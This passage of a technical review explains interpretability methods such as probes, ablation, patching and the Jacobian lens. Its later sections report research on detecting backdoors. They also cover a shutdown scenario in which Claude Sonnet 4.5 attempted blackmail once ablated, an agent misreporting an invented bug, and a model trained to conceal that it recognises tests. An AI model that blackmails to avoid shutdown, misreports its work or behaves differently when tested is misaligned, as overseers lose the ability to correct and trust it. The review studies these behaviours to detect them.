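Matching brackets is another task with known steps. In "( [ ] )", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode that bracket, the number of open brackets and the distance between brackets. Ablating the directions for number and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the matching bracket ruined it. Blocking attention is the broader intervention because it removes everything that the bracket's position supplies, while ablating a direction removes only what a linear probe has found.

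A probe can also find the right answer when the network gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only cases the model got wrong. The probe identified the correct answer from about 50 candidates 73.9% of the time. The information was still present in the final layer, so these errors can't be due to losing it in earlier layers.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, probed for a conversation partner's level of expertise, which the prompt never states. They had Llama-3.3-70B write 28 conversations between characters ranging from a school student to a professor, who never mentioned their credentials. Probe accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for guessing, and fell almost to chance by layer 40.

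For the causal test, they took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise. At one layer, they added the difference between the two activation vectors at the point where the model starts its reply. They then measured how far a probe at the last layer moved towards the other level:

effect = (patched − original) / (other conversation − original)

Each term is the probability that the last-layer probe gives to the other conversation's level. The effect was 0.01 for patches at layer 8 and 0.86 for patches at layer 36. Okamoto and Sarti interpret layer 36 as the point where expertise begins to influence the output.

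That interpretation goes further than the evidence. Adding the whole difference turns one conversation's vector into the other's, so it changes much more than expertise. After a patch at layer 8, later layers can use the unchanged conversation to undo the change. After a late patch, few layers remain to do so, and patching the last layer gives an effect near 1 by construction. The measure also relies on a probe in a part of the network where expertise is barely decodable. The model's output hardly changed. Some of its five most likely next tokens were different, but the divergence between the probability distributions was only about 10⁻⁸. Okamoto and Sarti call their preprint an initial demonstration, and it covers only one model and conversations generated by that model.

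In *Lagged Coupling*, a preprint from a company, Xun (2026) asks whether properties become readable earlier in training than they become causal. Xun tested six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight stages of training. Probes were nearly perfect in every model by step 1,000 of 143,000. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of adding random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. It made answers significantly worse in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

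The phrase "before they become causal" in the paper's subtitle is misleading, because most of the models never showed a causal effect. About two of 48 such tests would pass the threshold by chance, so the single positive result means little. The test was also insensitive. In the largest model, random directions typically changed the answer score by 0.033, twice the largest average effect that Xun measured for a probe direction in any model. A repetition on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly. The study also has no untrained baseline, so the near-perfect probes at step 1,000 may reflect properties that were easy to read from the prompt even before training.

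By the end of training, the largest model's own answer scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 91% of the time, up from 52%. The model must have been using some information about the answer, but apparently not from the direction the probe found.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* shows that two causal tests can give results that conflict with each other and with a probe's. Probes predicted whether a puzzle-solving network's path through a maze was valid with similar accuracy from its two internal states (95.7% and 92.1%). Ablating the high-level state throughout the run reduced the share of valid paths almost four times as much as ablating the low-level one. But when the researchers patched in a state from another maze partway through, the low-level state mattered more. Patching it caused a drop of 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards, while patching the high-level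 state had little effect until the final step.

The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many directions, few of them active at once, to look for a small set of important features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. This suggests that the computation is spread widely, but a feature's activity may be a poor guide to its importance. The researchers also don't report what score always giving the most common answer would get on the main probe tests, so it is hard to tell how impressive the probe results are.

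*Decodability is Not Causality* supports the second explanation. In its experiment on Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer falsely, removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe had much less effect than removing the probe's whole direction. But removing 16 features chosen by both activity and alignment changed 17.6% of the model's answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe had found something the model uses, but ranking features by alignment alone had obscured it.

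Most of the changes went from "true" to "false" (86 of 90 in one test), so the edit biased the model toward answering "false" and did not make it more truthful. In the paper's main comparison, removing features that affect both the probe and the output changed 12.2% of answers on statements not used to choose the features, compared with 8.5% for features that affect only the probe. The difference is real but modest, and it comes from one layer of one model.

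### When causal tests miss real use

An intervention may have no effect only because it targeted the wrong direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* used artificial image tokens to estimate a direction separating images from text in Chameleon-30B. Ablating this direction had no useful effect in 19 combinations of layers and strengths. The researchers then estimated the direction again using real images. Ablating the new direction in the middle layers lowered performance on spatial reasoning by 33.2 points more than on logical reasoning.

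Other components can also hide an effect by compensating for it. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, which completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. When researchers ablate them, backup heads that normally contribute little take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of a lost contribution, so ablating a component that adds 10 to the right word's score would lower the score by only 3.

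*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a search can easily overlook backup heads. When the researchers ablated one head at a time, the eight known backup heads ranked above other heads 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the three main heads were ablated, the figure rose to 94%.

Compensation can occur without spare copies of the removed heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in the same model that lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. When the main heads are removed, these two have less to suppress, so the score partly recovers. They account for 39% of the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds compensation on ordinary training text too, though it is imperfect and noisy. The amount of compensation may also depend on the value that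 replaces a removed head's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, the average and a value from another input as different doses of the same intervention, and each dose varies with the prompt.

The direction of patching matters for a similar reason. Suppose an answer requires both A and B. Replacing either one in a successful run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in a failed run doesn't repair it. If A or B alone is enough, as in the "or" network, replacing one doesn't break the answer, and restoring one repairs it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat replacing as a test of what is necessary and restoring as a test of what is sufficient.

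Derivatives have a further weakness, called saturation. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of this weight with respect to that position's score is only 0.000045. A researcher using this derivative would predict that lowering the score by 20 reduces the weight by 0.0009, but the weight actually falls almost to zero. *AtP* (2024) finds many such false negatives when researchers estimate the effects of patching from derivatives, and avoids them by calculating the change in attention weights exactly.

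That correction leaves some errors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that lowering the attention to one position raises it elsewhere. If the other positions supply similar information, the derivative is close to zero even though the information matters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, and corrects for it with second derivatives.

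Patches can also mislead by creating activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41r from the centre.

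This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But suppose a later unit becomes active only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5r. The sum never exceeds 1.41r inside the circle, so the unit is normally inactive. After the patch, the sum is 2r and the unit can change the output. This could make an unused property look important, or cancel the effect of one that the network does use. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with three common kinds of intervention, though they stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such studies wrong.

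Researchers disagree about how often dormant pathways matter in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the dispute and also cites a finding that a sufficiently flexible trained mapping can align any network with any algorithm. A causal test that uses a trained mapping therefore needs a check on the mapping's capacity, as a probe does.

A dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation for Darade and Thorat's results. It might disturb the answer, but it would be unlikely to produce the digit at the donor's position 99.84% of the time. Compensation is harder to rule out for the patches that changed nothing. The output positions could read N and B directly, and that direct reading might have overridden a quotient from D's token that serves only as a backup. Repeating the patches with the direct routes blocked would show whether the network can use that quotient instead.

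## Unspoken concepts in language models

A language model often needs a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor its answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to connect webs with spiders and spiders with the number 8. A probe can test for "spider" in the activations, but only if a researcher has thought of spiders in advance and collected labelled examples. A lens turns an activation from any layer into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess the concept first.

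Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens and compared it with two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. They work at the AI company Anthropic and mostly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their title refers to a theory that conscious thought is information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. They claim that language models similarly keep a small set of concepts available for reporting and reasoning, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

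### Three ways to turn an activation into words

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activation vector by an output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(U norm(h_L))

Here h_L is the residual stream after the last layer, L, and norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation h_ℓ from an earlier layer, ℓ:

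logit lens = softmax(U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens requires no training, but it assumes that a concept lies along the same direction in a middle layer as at the output. The method works better near the end of the network than near the start. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites evidence that it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

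The tuned lens first passes the activation through a trained matrix A_ℓ and adds a trained constant b_ℓ:

tuned lens = softmax(U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ, trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is therefore in effect a probe trained with the model's output as its labels.

The Jacobian lens uses a matrix that researchers calculate from the network's derivatives:

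J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each derivative relates the activation at position t to the final activation at position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these derivatives over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The average is a single matrix that stands in for all the layers after ℓ.

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, then J_ℓ h_ℓ = h_ℓ and the formula becomes the logit lens. This can be a reasonable approximation because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. At any one position, h_L = h_ℓ + F, where F is everything the later layers add, so the derivative of h_L with respect to h_ℓ is I + ∂F/∂h_ℓ. The logit lens keeps I and ignores ∂F/∂h_ℓ, which usually matters less when few layers remain.

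Suppose that activations have two entries, and the output matrix maps the first to "spider" and the second to "web". If the later layers swap the entries, J_ℓ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the activation h_ℓ = (0, 3), the logit lens returns "web", but J_ℓ h_ℓ is (3, 0), so the Jacobian lens correctly returns "spider".

Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in one sentence. Strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8" in the question about legs, but it would have other effects in a question about phobias. Averaging leaves mostly the tendency to make the model say "spider" and related words. The categorical Jacobian for proteins has the opposite purpose, since it measures effects within one particular sequence.

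### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational because its training rewards anything that predicts the output, whether or not it affects the output. In the network y = 3h₁, for example, if h₂ always equaled h₁, a trained map could predict y equally well from either, but the Jacobian would still be (3, 0) because only h₁ affects y.

In a language model, an early activation may indicate that the answer will be a colour before the model has computed which one. The tuned lens can then return the most likely colour and miss the intermediate steps. In one example, the model had to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 at the start of the network to 100 at the end. The logit lens returned "Mars"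 and "red" in the later layers but meaningless word fragments before layer 58.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant b_ℓ. This constant is the same for every input, so the advantage there is not evidence about the particular prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should need. The Jacobian lens recovered these words most reliably in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and larger for tasks such as translation and rhyme. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

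### Swapping spiders for ants

To find out whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers exchanged one for another. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row in the product U J_ℓ. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c holds the activation's coordinates along the two vectors and c′ holds the same numbers in reverse order. If the activation has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new one has 1 and 5. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer to the question about legs changed from "8" to "6".

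On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps might have worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some "6", so the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out the number of legs.

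A single swap can also change several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first, and 101 did so at double strength. Success ranged from 42 of 48 swaps for countries to none of 48 for number words at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't detect, although the lens did show 21, 42 and 49 in the right order when another model, Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

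### A small part with large effects

The swaps show that lens vectors affect the output, but another representation of the same concept might affect it just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector as a combination of 16 lens vectors with no negative weights. This lens component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

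In the naming test, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice for another item and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, using concept vectors from prompts that implied the unspoken concept. The lens component of those vectors, built from 25 lens vectors, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance.

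| Part swapped | Naming test, new item in top five | Two-step questions, new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the activation's coordinates along the relevant lens vectors at their original values. This prevented later layers from rebuilding the lens component out of the remainder.

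In the naming test, the researchers rescaled every swap to the same size. The lens component is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling strengthens it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The percentages therefore show which directions have more effect at a given strength, but not how much each contributes when nobody intervenes.

### How much of the result follows from the definition

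The naming test is partly circular because it measures how directions affect the words the model produces, and the lens selects those directions by their average effect on such words. The researchers acknowledge that some relationship is to be expected from the definition.

Suppose the lens vector for "rugby" is (1, 0) and the concept vector for rugby is (1, 4). The lens component is (1, 0), which holds 1/17 of the concept vector's squared length, or about 6%, and the remainder is (0, 4). For small changes, adding a vector to the activation changes the score for "rugby" on average by the vector's dot product with the lens vector. For the remainder, this is 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0. The definition therefore guarantees that the lens predicts no effect of the remainder on naming rugby, however long the remainder is.

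The gap between 59% and 5% is still some evidence, because the swaps are large changes in particular prompts, and an average of small effects might not have predicted their results. The 0% in the last row is weaker evidence. Near the output, the lens vector for a word is almost the same as the output matrix row that scores the word. If the researchers held that coordinate fixed in the last layers too, hardly any intervention could have made the model output the word.

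The two-step questions are less circular, because the model has to produce "6" rather than "ant". Holding the coordinates for "ant" fixed doesn't directly fix the score for "6", so the drop from 28% to 6% suggests that much of the remainder's effect on reasoning passes through the lens component. But 28% is well above zero, so the remainder clearly has some influence on reasoning, even if it is indirect.

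In another control, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any it detected. They added the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while the model was reading the question. The model usually reported the right concept but didn't write the word elsewhere in its reply, so the vector does more than make the model write the word immediately.

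In a training experiment, Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflection. They then tested it without that question on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Ablating the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so the ablation did not simply make any model less honest.

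This supports the claim that the lens vectors affect behaviour, but it does not fully remove the circularity. The score depends on what the model writes, and removing the vectors for words such as "truth" may make an admission harder to express. In a second test of honesty, ablation undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse.

### Information the model uses without naming it

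The lens also fails to show many properties that the model evidently uses. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model either for the next word of a passage or for the name of a grammatical property, such as the next word's part of speech, and then gave it the same passage in both cases. In one example, the model continued correctly with the adjective "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" or a similar token appeared at three positions in the passage.

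The same thing happened with verb tense. The model's continuation stayed in the past tense although "past" didn't appear in the lens, and the word appeared once the researchers asked the model when the events took place. They found similar patterns for British spelling, formality, singular and plural, and tone. These examples show that a model could pass an agreement test without "singular" or "plural" appearing in the lens. Because they are individual examples, they don't establish how often the lens misses a property.

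Comparing the lens with a trained probe separates the two kinds of information more clearly. The researchers built a probe for tense from the difference between average activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences, and removed its lens component. Real past-tense sentences moved the probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the lens's list but the probe barely moved. The probe therefore followed the tense of the text, while the lens followed whether the model had the concept of past tense ready to express.

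Whether a model needs a concept to be expressible also depends on the task. When the model continued a text with lines about 46 characters long, it broke its line at roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. The line break did not move when the researchers swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. When they asked the model for the line's length, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

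A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to continue the text or to name an author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The lens is built from average effects, so a word's presence doesn't prove that the model is using it in a particular prompt.

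The Jacobian lens shows concepts that a model is disposed to express, including some that never appear in its output. It misses other information that affects the output, so a concept's absence from the lens is not evidence that the model fails to represent or use it.

### Choices behind the lens

The Jacobian lens comes from the model's own weights and needs no labels for concepts, but researchers still choose which texts and positions to average over, whether a change may alter attention, and which late layer to treat as the end. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer before the end by default, because including the last layer sometimes added meaningless words.

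Their checks suggest that most of these choices matter little. A lens built from only 10 prompts beat the other two lenses at recovering unspoken words. The variants they tried gave broadly similar results, and restricting the kinds of text brought no meaningful improvement. However, they judged the variants partly by whether the lens returned the concepts they expected, so human expectations can influence the choice of method even though the Jacobian uses no concept labels.

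The vocabulary is a more serious restriction. The lens has one vector per token, and many words consist of several tokens, so it can show only the fragment "phot" for "photosynthesis", and a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as one idea. The researchers' alternative, the template lens, averages activations from passages that lead up to a given word. This gives vectors for words of several tokens, but someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

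The split between the lens component and the remainder also depends on how many lens vectors are used. There are more tokens than entries in an activation, so combinations of lens vectors may be able to describe any activation completely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors, usually to 25 or fewer. For example, suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 2). With one vector, the best approximation is (2.5, 2.5), which leaves a remainder of (0.5, −0.5). With two vectors, there is no remainder. The researchers call their limit somewhat arbitrary, though they base it on how many lens vectors improve the approximation more than random directions do.

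For these reasons, the lens is best understood as an approximation of a structure in the model. The researchers also found this structure in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it did not come from training the model to be an assistant. They don't know when it appears during training to predict text, or whether small models have it.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict the original results. It compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens by how highly each ranked the model's own next token. On the small version of GPT-2, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. On the medium version, the Jacobian lens did better at only 1 of 23 layers, by a single rank.

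Predicting the next token is probably the wrong test. In the question about legs, a lens that ranks "spider" above "8" in a middle layer has revealed the unspoken step, but this test counts that ranking as an error. The GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it doesn't test the paper's main claim.

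The replication also tested tokens one to five places further ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. This result is a somewhat stronger objection, since the lens includes effects on later positions. But the lens averages those effects over many texts, so they need not predict the words of a particular text. A fairer replication would use questions that small models can answer and check whether the lens reveals the unspoken step. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for the Jacobian lens to correct.

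Scores based on rank can be misleading. In the replication, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers when only the largest 1% of its entries were kept, but it did so by returning commas, spaces and other common tokens for almost every prompt.

### Finding out what fine-tuning added

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lens on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have various backdoors and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They then extracted the main directions from the difference at each layer and used the lens to turn them into a list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

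The Jacobian lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the word's rank when all the layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. A newer version, the J++-lens, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings and ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them.

The J++-lens depends more on human labels. It sorts activations into eight clusters, calculates an average Jacobian for each, and combines these Jacobians with weights fitted to tasks whose unspoken steps are known. Those tasks don't involve backdoors, so the target words can't have come from them. But the fitting favours the kinds of concept that the lens's designers expected to find.

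The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that a set of refusal words that had looked like a detection was not a sign of the backdoor. Calculating the scores also requires a target word that a real auditor would not have. The study therefore shows that a better lens can make weight differences easier to read, but not that the lens alone can detect a backdoor.

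### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Language models sometimes recognise that they are in a safety test and behave better as a result. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model replied. When the researchers ablated the lens vectors for these and similar words, the share of responses mentioning a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is evidence that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, although the model still did not attempt blackmail in most cases.

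It is harder to detect this recognition when the model never mentions it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared trained probes with other detection methods in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, and largely suppressed any mention of the test in its reasoning. They then labelled each response by whether it contained the sign. They built every detection method on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant.

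They compared ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's output, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The best lens score was the log probability of words about testing minus the log probability of words about ordinary use. The table shows how often each method ranked a response with the sign above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The activations come from just before the model began to reason.

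| Prompts | Best linear probe | Best lens score | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning questions | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The lens has the highest median, but that is a weak reason to prefer it to probes. It was clearly better than the best probe on EvalAwareBench, clearly worse on BBH, and close to it on WildChat. The lens also had 22 chances to produce a good score, compared with ten for the probes, and another lens score reached a median of only 0.531. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

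The high scores on BBH require particular caution because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973. A method could therefore score well by detecting the wording of the prompt.

The low scores elsewhere may be partly due to the label. Telling the model that it was not taking a test almost eliminated the sign, so the idea of a test does affect it. But without such a statement, the sign mostly followed the features of exam-style questions. It was weakly and negatively associated with the original model's remarks about the purpose behind a request, which were most common on the safety benchmarks. A lens or probe that correctly detected when the model recognized such a purpose could therefore still predict the sign badly.
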